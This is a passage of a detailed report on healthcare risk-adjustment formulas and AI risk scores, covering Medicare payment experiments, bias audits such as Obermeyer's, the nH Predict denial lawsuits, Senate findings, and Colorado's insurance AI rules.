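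Adding categories gave the highest R-squared but did the least for the people with the largest underpayment. The constraint brought net compensation for mental illness as a whole to zero by overpaying for people with mental illness alone, while leaving a $434 loss on those who were also physically ill. A regulator who looked only at the overall average would have missed this problem, which Bergquist and colleagues found by checking the two groups separately.

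All three changes lowered payments for people with heart disease alone, a group the formula already underpaid. Because total payments were fixed, raising payments for some people meant lowering them for others.

A second test added an indicator for low-income areas to the formula. People in the poorer 60 percent of the sample, ranked by the median income of their postal area, used $162 less care than people in richer areas after adjusting for health, age and sex. The standard formula paid $10,055 for each of them, $127 more than they cost, because it paid for their illnesses at the national rate. Adding the indicator removed the extra $127. The predictive ratio improved to exactly 1, but insurers lost a reason to enrol people who were already getting less care.

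Raising the recorded spending of people in poorer areas by 10 percent increased payments for them by only $25, because little in the formula distinguishes them from other people. Combining the higher spending data with an indicator raised payments by $867. Much of that increase was new money, since the average payments reported for the two income groups imply that total payments rose by about 6 percent.

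### Adding reinsurance

A few very large bills account for so much of the variation in spending that a small reinsurance fund can considerably improve the payment formula's overall fit. In *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems*, McGuire, Zink and Rose (2020) asked whether this gain could offset the fit a regulator would lose by adding group constraints and simplifying the formula.

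They used the formula for the individual insurance Marketplaces and the claims of 5 million privately insured people. That formula uses diagnoses from the same year as the spending, as well as prescriptions, so its R-squared of 36.8 percent isn't comparable with Medicare's. The formula covered 91 percent of the costs of people with cancer, 83 percent for heart disease, 81 percent for mental illness and all of the costs for diabetes.

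McGuire and colleagues first removed every drug variable, since a single prescription could bring an insurer thousands of dollars. They then set aside 1 percent of funds to refund insurers 80 percent of costs above a threshold, and required total payments to equal total costs for each of the four disease groups. With these changes, payments, including refunds, explained 52.7 percent of the variation in spending. On new data, the four groups' payment ratios were 1.01 or 1.02, and the ratios for 15 of 17 broader disease groups moved closer to 1. Much of the money came from lower payments for people with no recorded illness, whose average overpayment fell from $2,258 to $855.

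Reinsurance produced all of the gain in fit. With reinsurance and no constraints, payments explained 55.7 percent of the variation, and adding the constraints lowered that figure by 3 percentage points. But the constraints produced the gain for sick groups. When the researchers kept the reinsurance and held the four ratios near their old values, only 4 of the 17 disease groups improved. This agrees with the earlier simulation by Ellis and colleagues, in which reinsurance did least to reduce selection incentives.

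Reinsurance also gives an insurer less reason to control spending on its most expensive patients, because the insurer pays only a fifth of each additional dollar. Neither R-squared nor the ratios measure this effect. *Tradeoffs in the Design of Health Plan Payment Systems* (Geruso and McGuire, 2014) therefore grades payment systems on both fit and "power", the strength of the incentive to control costs.

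McGuire and colleagues then removed diagnoses using lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps the most predictive variables and drops the rest. With 49 of the 94 condition variables kept, the system still explained 50.8 percent of the variation. With 18, it explained 6.7 percent, and the formula itself, without the refunds, had an R-squared of −25.6 percent, meaning it predicted worse than a flat payment would have.

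Yet the payment ratios for the four named groups were still 1.01 or 1.02. The constraints had forced these ratios close to 1 by distorting the few remaining weights, much as the r² term predicts when a formula has poor proxies for a group. An auditor who checked only those four ratios would have approved the formula, even though the ratio for patients with haemophilia, whose condition was no longer in it, had fallen from 1.0 to less than 0.3.

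### Fair spending targets

The low-income result raises a harder question about race and ethnicity. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) studied it in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, using the records of 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare who were 65 or over and had no Medicaid. They built a close copy of CMS's formula, with 86 condition categories and an indicator for each county, and used it to predict 2019 spending from 2018 diagnoses.

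The formula overpaid for most minority groups. Hispanic people cost $6,550 on average, $1,088 less than the formula predicted. Reitsma and colleagues attribute the low spending largely to barriers to care. People who can't easily see a doctor cost less than others with the same diagnoses, but the formula pays based on the diagnoses. If CMS adjusted the formula to match what Hispanic members cost today, it would cut payments for them by an average of $1,088 each, and the new payments would reflect those barriers to care.

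Reitsma and colleagues therefore replaced observed spending with a "fair spending target". They fitted a regression to data from non-Hispanic White people only, using age, sex, county, the number of payment conditions and whether the person first qualified through disability. They used it to estimate what people in each minority group would have cost with the same access to care as non-Hispanic White people. The last column of the table adds the extra payment to the current gap.

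| Group | Actual spending | Net compensation now | Extra payment to reach target | Net compensation at target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | +$300 | −$148 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | +$604 | +$2,117 |
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | +$518 | +$1,209 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | +$513 | +$1,601 |

A simpler alternative, modelled on the bonus that Medicare pays to highly rated plans, added $417 for each person in these groups, or 5 percent of average spending.

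The researchers tried two ways of reaching the targets. Constrained regression fits the formula with a constraint for each group and another that keeps total payments unchanged. Postprocessing corrects the predictions after fitting, adding a fixed amount for each member of a minority group and subtracting a fixed amount for each non-Hispanic White member. Based on the table's figures, the subtraction would be about $68 a person, on top of the $129 by which the formula already underpays for non-Hispanic White members.

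Both methods reached the targets with almost no loss of fit. The original formula explained 12.7 percent of the variation, constrained regression 12.6 percent and postprocessing 12.7 percent. But the methods distribute the money differently. Postprocessing gives the same amount to every member of a group and depends on Medicare's race records, which contain many errors. Constrained regression raises the weights on conditions that are more common in minority groups, so it also pays more for anyone else who has those conditions. It generally directed more money than postprocessing did to members in socially disadvantaged counties, whatever their race.

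The targets are debatable. The regression used to set them counts a person's payment conditions but does not distinguish heart failure from a milder disease, so some of the estimated gap could reflect differences in illness. Conversely, if doctors underdiagnose minority patients, these patients look healthier than they are and the target is too low. Reitsma and colleagues present the targets as a test of the method and say that policymakers should set the real ones after wide consultation.

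Once a regulator adopts such a target, the usual group measure is misleading. For Black members, the predictive ratio against actual spending is 1.09 under the current formula, within the range of 0.90 to 1.10 that CMS considers reasonably accurate. At the target it would be 1.16, so CMS's test would count the correction as an error. Bergquist and colleagues note more generally that R-squared and predictive ratios compare payments with current spending, even when the purpose is to change that spending.

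It's also uncertain whether paying more would improve care. Bergquist and colleagues assume that insurers spend more on people they are paid more to cover. But private plans are already paid more for most minority groups than the observed cost of their care, and disparities in access persist in Medicare Advantage. Bergquist and colleagues would reply that the surplus is too small to make insurers compete for these members. That may be true, but it would be hard to disprove, because any surplus that failed to help could be called too small.

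### Machine-learned payment formulas

Franklin, the machine-learned model from Shenfeld and colleagues, does not use CMS's disease categories. It turns each diagnosis code into a list of 50 numbers, so that codes that often occur in the same patients have similar lists. It then groups the codes into 250 clusters and scores each patient on how closely any of their codes matches each cluster. A sequence of decision trees, each trained on the errors of the ones before it, converts those scores into a predicted cost.

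The size of the improvement depends heavily on the scale. Franklin explains 44 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15 percent for the CMS-HCC model. In dollars, it explains only one percentage point more of the variation than the CMS-HCC model, and the average error falls only from $7,409 to $7,223. On a logarithmic scale, mistaking a $100 patient for a $200 one counts as much as mistaking a $10,000 patient for a $20,000 one, so a model can improve its score by separating low-cost patients from very low-cost ones.

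That ability is still useful to Medicare. Shenfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that the current formula overpredicts costs by 46 percent, or nearly $1,200 a person, for people with no payment conditions. They also simulated insurers that attract members who cost less than their scores predict. In these simulations, which they call suggestive at best, replacing the CMS-HCC model with Franklin reduced the resulting overpayment by 16 to 21 percent.

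The gain in accuracy can have a drawback for minority groups. Franklin places 22.9 percent of Hispanic people and 15.8 percent of Black people in the tenth of the population with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 12.2 and 10.1 percent under the CMS-HCC model. Franklin is closer to actual spending, which puts 23.1 percent of Hispanic people and 16.0 percent of Black people in the lowest tenth. But a formula that tracks low spending more closely would tend to reduce the surplus that Reitsma and colleagues want to enlarge. Bergquist and colleagues warned in 2019 that better prediction would not fix a payment system whose outcome data reflect poor access to care. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a fairer model may need variables that capture disparities in spending.

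Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that Franklin would be harder to manipulate, because the effect of a code depends on the patient's other codes and can be negative. But Franklin brings back nearly all the discretionary codes that CMS excludes, and an insurer could lose money by recording a true diagnosis whose effect is negative. Shenfeld and colleagues also suggest that CMS could publish the model or provide a tool for calculating scores. With either, an insurer could use a computer to try out codes until it found ones that raised its payments.

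### What CMS has asked for

CMS raised the idea of an AI formula in its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Proposed Rule* (November 25, 2025) and asked for comments as part of a wider question about competition. It was concerned that the current system may disadvantage smaller and newer plans and encourage insurers to invest in coding. In the same document, CMS proposed to drop a requirement that insurers' coverage-approval committees analyse health equity every year and publish the results. This would leave outsiders with less evidence about how groups fare.

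Since then, CMS has kept its existing formula for 2027 and concentrated on the diagnoses that go into it.

In September 2026, Duke University's Margolis Institute for Health Policy published a white paper, *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment*. It treats coding intensity and poor accuracy as symptoms of a system built around the data, technology and policies of two decades ago. It proposes that CMS first decide what risk adjustment should accomplish and let that guide reform, along with better prediction. The experiments support making that decision first, because Franklin and the fair spending targets would move payments for Hispanic members in opposite directions, and no measure of fit can be used to determine which is right.

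### What old claims can't show

In all these experiments, the researchers changed only the payments. The patients in the data had already chosen their coverage, and their doctors had already recorded their diagnoses and treated them. Real insurers would respond to the new payments. After Medicare began paying for diagnoses in 2004, people joining private plans had higher scores than earlier joiners but cost no more. No one could have learned this by refitting the formula to claims from the 1990s. A 180 percent increase in the weight on schizophrenia might lead insurers to improve psychiatric care, or to search old charts for the diagnosis.

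Reitsma and colleagues left insurers' responses out of their study. In their policy brief, *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), they say that reform would need other measures to stop insurers from weakening its effects. The Netherlands could provide better evidence, because it has used constrained regression in its actual payment formula for people with several chronic illnesses.

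The experiments also provide little evidence about groups that the researchers didn't name. In the Marketplace study, the two disease groups that did not improve were complications of pregnancy and conditions around birth, which shared the fewest members with the four named groups. Zink and Rose found in simulations that correcting payment for one group generally neither helped nor harmed a second. Researchers can search for underpaid groups defined by several characteristics at once, as Zink and Rose did in 2021, but only using recorded characteristics, and insurance data rarely include income or housing. Zink and Rose warn that when people choose the groups, they may favour large ones with well-funded advocacy organisations.

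## What audits of AI risk scores in health care and insurance have found

When a hospital uses predicted spending to decide which patients get extra care, the score can predict a group's costs accurately and still understate how much care the group needs.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), audited a commercial risk score that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. The audited tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year.

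The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who were to consider whether the programme would help.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar average costs. At the median score, the average was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. If the predictions had exactly matched White patients' costs, the predictive ratio for Black patients would have been about 0.97 at the median and 0.96 at the top. Both are well within CMS's usual range of 0.90 to 1.10, so the score would have passed a group test on cost.

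The algorithm would have failed the same test on health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Diagnosis counts can mislead if doctors diagnose one group more fully than another, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which don't depend on the diagnosis codes in insurance claims. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

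The two results are consistent because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, lower trust in the health care system, and doctors' biases. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a White patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's. At a predicted cost of $8,000, a White patient would have four conditions and a Black patient would have five, and predicting cost more accurately would not close that gap.

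The gap affected which patients got help. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The often-quoted 46.5 percent figure depends on knowing patients' actual conditions, which a hospital choosing patients in advance would have to predict.

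### Changing what the score predicts

To see what a hospital could achieve in practice, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the target variable. One predicted total cost, the second predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, which better care might avoid, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest, among patients kept out of the training data.

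| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that judged the models by cost would have chosen the first model. Switching to the third would have captured 27 percent less of the total cost but 41 percent more of the chronic conditions, and nearly doubled the share of Black patients. As with Reitsma and colleagues' fair spending targets, measures of fit could not determine which of these the programme should prioritise.

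The hospital's doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled in the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9 percent. This result is a reason to be cautious when a hospital or insurer says that a person makes the final decision.

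After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the score's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. The manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the score's target to a combination of health and cost, but kept the same kinds of data and the same training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84 percent reduction. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer to build a better version for a future release.

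The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was defensible, because care management is partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. An auditor who checked how well the score predicted cost, and compared the results by race, would still have missed the problem.

### Group checks on newer hospital models

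Until recently, researchers often published clinical prediction models without comparing the models' results across groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None of the articles evaluated a fairness metric, which is a measure for making such comparisons.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes an audit of a population health model, the same broad type of tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The model's targets, emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays, resemble the "avoidable cost" in the earlier experiment. Poor access to care can also affect these targets, but often by raising them, because patients who can't see a doctor may end up in the emergency department. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients made fewer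 outpatient visits than White patients but almost twice as many emergency visits.

The BE-FAIR audit found that calibration differed by race and ethnicity. For hospital stays, the auditors concluded that it was slightly better for African American and Hispanic patients than for White patients. The model's predictions were far too high for everyone, because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. Such a model gives an average patient about a 50 percent chance of a hospital stay, even if the real chance is 5 percent.

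A score that is more accurate for Black patients may still disadvantage them when a programme has limited places. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 60 percent, 10 percent of White patients and 14 percent of Black patients go to hospital. The prediction is closer to the truth for Black patients, but they get the same priority as White patients who are at lower risk. The audit found signs of this pattern among patients with high scores. It also found that Asian American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients visited the emergency department more often than White patients with the same prediction. When a score is used to rank people, an auditor should compare outcomes between groups at the same score, as well as comparing each group's outcomes with its predictions.

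A model that passes an audit may not stay accurate. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models, for death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, from 2014 to 2023. Accuracy and calibration worsened in all three. The researchers updated each model when its overall calibration worsened, twice for death, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. The updates restored accuracy and calibration in the readmission model. In the other two, they stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy.

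Updates of this kind can leave group errors in place. If a hospital applies the same correction to every score, patients who had equal scores will still have equal scores. If Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score before the update, they will still be sicker after it. The hospital has to repeat the group check after an update, even when the overall figures have recovered.

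Several audits from 2026 tested research models rather than scores in use, but they show how a good overall result can hide worse results for some groups. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts death within 30 days among 9,806 intensive care patients. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, was 0.897 overall and 0.853 among patients aged 80 or over, who had the highest death rate. Predicted and actual death rates also differed by 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and by 3.0 points, in the opposite direction, for patients of other or unknown race. The researchers marked both groups for recalibration before any hospital used the model. With only 895 Black patients, chance could easily produce a gap of about a point, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of groups they checked.

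Other researchers found no material gap in performance by age or sex. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tested a model for predicting hospital admission on 77,481 emergency visits. Overall, its predicted admission rates differed from the actual rates by an average of 1.4 percentage points. AUROC was 0.809 and 0.815 in the two age groups, split at 65, and 0.818 and 0.815 for women and men.

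Those figures are good evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well within each group, but AUROC can't show whether predictions are too low for a whole group. If someone halved every older patient's predicted risk, the order of the older patients would stay the same, and so would their AUROC. Death is in one respect a safer target than admission, because admission is a doctor's decision. If doctors admitted one group too rarely, the model would learn to predict fewer admissions for that group, and an audit that compared its predictions with actual admissions would find no error.

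*Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* used a different group measure, the false-negative rate, which is the share of patients with a bad outcome whom the model failed to flag. The researchers considered the ratio between two groups' rates acceptable if it was between 0.80 and 1.25, and most were. In one type of heart failure, the model missed Black patients less often than White patients (a ratio of 0.78). In the other type, it missed Hispanic patients more often (a ratio of 1.22), which the researchers called a disparity although it was within their range. Three correction methods reduced the gaps but slightly lowered accuracy.

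It is less clear what those ratios mean for patients. The false-negative rate is calculated only among people who had the outcome, which creates the same problem as testing a payment formula on people who turned out to have high costs. A well-calibrated model will miss a larger share of cases in a group where the outcome is rare, because fewer people in that group have high scores.

### Predicting how long patients need nursing care

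The best-known score linked to limits on coverage is nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a critic of the industry, also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

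A target like this could harm patients even if every prediction were right on average. Suppose 100 patients look alike in the data, but 80 of them need 14 days in a nursing facility and 20 need 29 days. The best prediction for each is the average, 17 days. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, the 80 have all the care they need, but the other 20 lose 12 days each.

The tool's predictive ratio for these patients would be exactly 1. Medicare can pay an insurer the average for 100 patients because the insurer pools the money, but patients who recover early can't pass their spare days to those who need longer. The loss falls on the patients who are the most expensive to care for. An auditor could find it with a group test only if the 20 had something in common, such as frailty, that appeared in the records. (The harm would be smaller if naviHealth applied the target to each employee's average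 and not to each patient, since long stays could then offset short ones.)

### What the lawsuits allege

Members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. A month later, members sued Humana, which also used naviHealth's services, in Kentucky. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuits allege that the insurers improperly denied care by using nH Predict in place of the medical review that members were promised. According to Potter and JD Supra, they also allege that about 90 percent of appeals succeeded and that the insurers knew only about 0.2 percent of members would appeal.

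The 90 percent covers only denials that patients appealed, so it isn't the tool's error rate, though people often quote it as one. If patients appeal 2 of every 1,000 denials and win 90 percent of the time, they prove an average of 1.8 denials wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 998. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.2 percent to almost 100 percent, depending on whether the patients who appealed had unusually strong cases.

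Success rates also vary with the setting. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* followed 453 admissions to one nursing facility in 2024 and 2025. Forty-seven patients appealed their discharge date and 11 won, or 23 percent. This shows that 90 percent isn't a safe figure for nursing-care appeals in general. It doesn't refute the lawsuits, because 20 of the 47 patients were in traditional Medicare and the facility itself had set some of the dates.

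Both insurers deny the central allegation. UnitedHealth told the court that the idea that nH Predict made coverage decisions was a "faulty premise". McKnight's reported that Humana called the claims false and argued that members first had to go through Medicare's four-step appeals process.

### What courts and investigators have established

No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) settled a dispute over documents in March but left that question for later. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

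In August 2025, a judge in Kentucky allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and bad faith to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge found the claims legally sufficient but did not decide whether they were true.

Neither case is near a verdict. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue for all affected members. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The plaintiffs in the Humana case had until June 25, 2026 to request certification, and told the court in May that they needed more time (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Order*, 2026).

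Congressional investigators have established more about denials than about the software. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS to examine requests for post-acute care, the care patients need after a hospital stay. The three companies together cover nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of these requests in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022.

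The timing fits the lawsuits' account, because UnitedHealthcare was automating its reviews in those years and naviHealth had begun to manage post-acute care. But denials can also rise without a new algorithm. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after it held training sessions urging reviewers to question requests for that care. The subcommittee found no evidence of how far Humana used predictive technology to deny care. It called the denial data troubling regardless of whether software or human discretion was responsible.

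The documents also show that insurers had tested some of these tools themselves. UnitedHealthcare's trial of one automated model produced faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, the additional denials came from evidence that the first reviewers had missed. CVS tested a model built to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. The results in the subcommittee's summary cover speed, denials and savings, but not whether patients recovered or whether the errors fell more heavily on some patients than on others.

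Denials have remained high. In mid-2026, two senators wrote to the three insurers about new findings from the health department's inspector general. Humana had denied 13.5 percent of requests for nursing facilities by June 2024, up from 6.3 percent in 2022, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Humana denied 72 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers averaged 41 percent.

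According to the letter, almost none of Humana's nursing-facility denials stood. If that covers every denial, not just those patients appealed, it is much stronger evidence of wrongful denials than the 90 percent figure in the lawsuits. It still doesn't show what part a prediction played in the denials. The inspector general said it was unclear why some insurers' rates were so much higher than others'.

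### What each auditor could see

CMS publishes the weights in its payment formula and the predictive ratios for many groups, so Reitsma and colleagues could build a close copy of the formula and test it by race and ethnicity. None of the outside auditors of commercial scores had as much information when they started.

| Auditor | What the auditor had | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers studying Medicare's formula | Published weights, disease categories and group results | Private insurers' actual costs for each group |
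| Obermeyer and colleagues | Scores, inputs, target variable, costs and laboratory results from one hospital | Whether the gap existed nationally, until the manufacturer checked |
| U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | More than 280,000 pages of company documents, plus denial figures | Whether software or staff caused the denials |
| Plaintiffs against UnitedHealth | A right to documents on the tool's purpose, development, oversight and use | How the tool calculates its predictions |
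| Researchers for *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* | Patient charts from one nursing facility | Whether a prediction lay behind any discharge date |

Obermeyer and colleagues got access through a hospital that was a customer of the manufacturer. The hospital held the scores and the patients' records, so the researchers didn't need to contact the manufacturer until they had finished, and they signed no confidentiality agreement. Because they knew what the score predicted, they could trace the gap to the target variable. Without the laboratory results and diagnoses, they could have tested the score only against cost, and it would have passed that test.

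The plaintiffs in Minnesota have a court order for documents but may learn less about accuracy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI review board assessed it. The court also ordered disclosure of records on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. But it refused to order disclosure of the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool, because it found they weren't relevant to a contract claim.

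That follows from the legal question. If UnitedHealth promised that doctors would decide and used a computer instead, it broke the promise even if the computer's predictions were right. The plaintiffs could win without anyone finding out whether the predictions were too low for frail patients. They have also asked for UnitedHealth's bids to CMS and the data behind the parts on post-acute care. UnitedHealth has resisted, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The plaintiffs want to use the bids to calculate how much members overpaid for their coverage, which would not test the tool's accuracy either.

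An auditor could test nH Predict for group errors without the source code, using a list of past predictions with each patient's characteristics and outcome. Choosing which outcome to use is harder. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day and most patients then leave, the recorded length of stay will match the prediction, and the tool will look accurate for every group. The auditor would need outcomes that don't match the prediction simply because the insurer acted on it, such as whether patients could walk or dress themselves when they left, or how long similar patients stay under traditional Medicare.

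## What regulators require of insurers' and hospitals' risk scores

Few insurers or hospitals have to collect the outcome data that such a test would need. Regulators have written many rules against unfair scores, but none of the main US rules in force sets a numerical limit on how much a score's results may differ between groups. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Groups named | Numerical limit | Who sees results |
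|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2021 insurance law | In force, no set test | Race, religion, sex, disability and similar traits | None | State regulator |
| Colorado's draft test for life insurers | Not adopted | Race and ethnicity | 5 points or 5 percent | State regulator |
| Colorado's general AI law | Due January 1, 2027 | None | None | No group test |
| State commissioners' bulletin and examination tool | Guidance and pilot | None | None | State regulators |
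| New York's 2024 circular letter | Guidance | Classes protected by existing law | None | State regulator, on request |
| US rule on patient care decision tools | Full duties began May 2025 | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | None | No routine report |
| EU AI Act, life and health insurance | Delayed | Left open | None | National authorities |
| Medicare Advantage health equity analysis | Repealed 2026 | Low income, disability | None | The public |

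### Colorado's law on outside data

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by any trait the law lists. Outside data include credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and court records. The law covers marketing, pricing, claims and utilisation management, which is the insurer's review of whether care is necessary.

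That probably doesn't cover most of the scores discussed so far, despite its broad wording. The testing provisions apply only to models that use outside data, and the score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited used insurance claims. A separate clause bans unfair discrimination in any insurance practice but doesn't require testing. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, apart from rules on licensing and solvency.

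Under the law, discrimination is unfair if a model correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. An insurer can therefore charge a group more if that group costs more to insure. The insurer must tell the state's insurance commissioner what data it uses and how, maintain a process for finding discrimination, report the results, and have an officer attest that the process is running. The commissioner must give the insurer a reasonable time to fix any problem.

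The regulator may publish aggregated data, but insurers' filings are exempt from public records requests and subpoenas, and nobody can use them as evidence in a private lawsuit. Plaintiffs like those suing UnitedHealth therefore could not get an insurer's test results from the regulator.

The legislature left the tests to the Colorado Division of Insurance, which has written rules on governance but not on statistics. Its Regulation 10-1-1 at first applied only to life insurers. The division extended it to car and health insurers from October 15, 2025, and since July 1, 2026 those insurers have had to produce evidence of compliance on request, according to InsureReinsure (2025). The regulation also requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing each year, and insurers asked what to write when the division had not said what testing it wanted. The division waived the requirement in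 *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the division reissued the waiver on June 10, 2026. The waiver will last for each type of insurance until the division adopts a test for that type.

### The draft test, worked through

The division proposed a test for life insurers on September 27, 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The proposal never became law, but unlike the other rules, it specifies a calculation.

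Life insurers rarely know an applicant's race. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, the insurer would estimate it from the applicant's name and address. The insurer would then fit a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to test whether Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants were approved less often than White applicants. The regression could adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy.

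A gap would lead to further testing only if it was statistically significant (p < 0.05) and at least 5 percentage points. The invented figures below leave out the optional adjustments, so each gap is a simple difference in approval rates.

| Estimated group | Applicants | Approved | Gap | p-value | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| White | 10,000 | 90% | – | – | – |
| Black | 1,000 | 83% | 7 points | below 0.001 | Test each variable |
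| Hispanic | 1,000 | 87% | 3 points | 0.003 | Stop |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 50 | 84% | 6 points | 0.16 | Stop |

The last group's gap is above the limit, but with only 50 applicants it could easily be due to chance, so the insurer may stop. A small insurer could pass every year this way.

The insurer would examine the gap among Black applicants by fitting two more regressions, one with all its underwriting variables and one that added estimated race. It would then compare the coefficients on outside data, such as credit scores, in the two regressions. Suppose the coefficient on credit score is 0.50 without race and 0.42 with it. The drop suggests that credit score was partly a proxy for race, and the insurer would have to remedy the problem and test again.

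At the second stage, the draft treats a variable as unfairly discriminatory if the two coefficients differ at all. Almost every coefficient changes a little when an analyst adds a variable, and in logistic regression this happens even if the new variable is unrelated to the old one. If applied literally, this rule would fail nearly all the outside data of any insurer that reached the second stage.

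A similar test applies to prices. If the average premium is $2.00 per $1,000 of cover and Hispanic customers pay a significantly higher $2.12, the 6 percent excess triggers the second stage, whereas a 4 percent excess, at $2.08, would not. Insurers would report to the division every April, and those that broke the rules could face fines, orders to stop, or the loss of their licence.

Errors in estimating race would make gaps look smaller. If one in five applicants labelled Black were White, a true gap of 6 points would appear as 4.8, and the insurer would pass.

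A bigger weakness is that neither stage uses claims data. Suppose two racial groups each pay $1,000 a year on average, and their expected claims are $900 and $700. The test finds no gap, although the second group pays $300 more than it costs and the first only $100 more, so a score with a poor predictive ratio can pass. If one group instead pays 6 percent more because its claims are 6 percent higher, that would trigger the second stage, even though the 2021 law's own definition allows for differences in cost. A score can therefore fail the draft test even if its predictive ratio is perfect.

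### Colorado's general AI law

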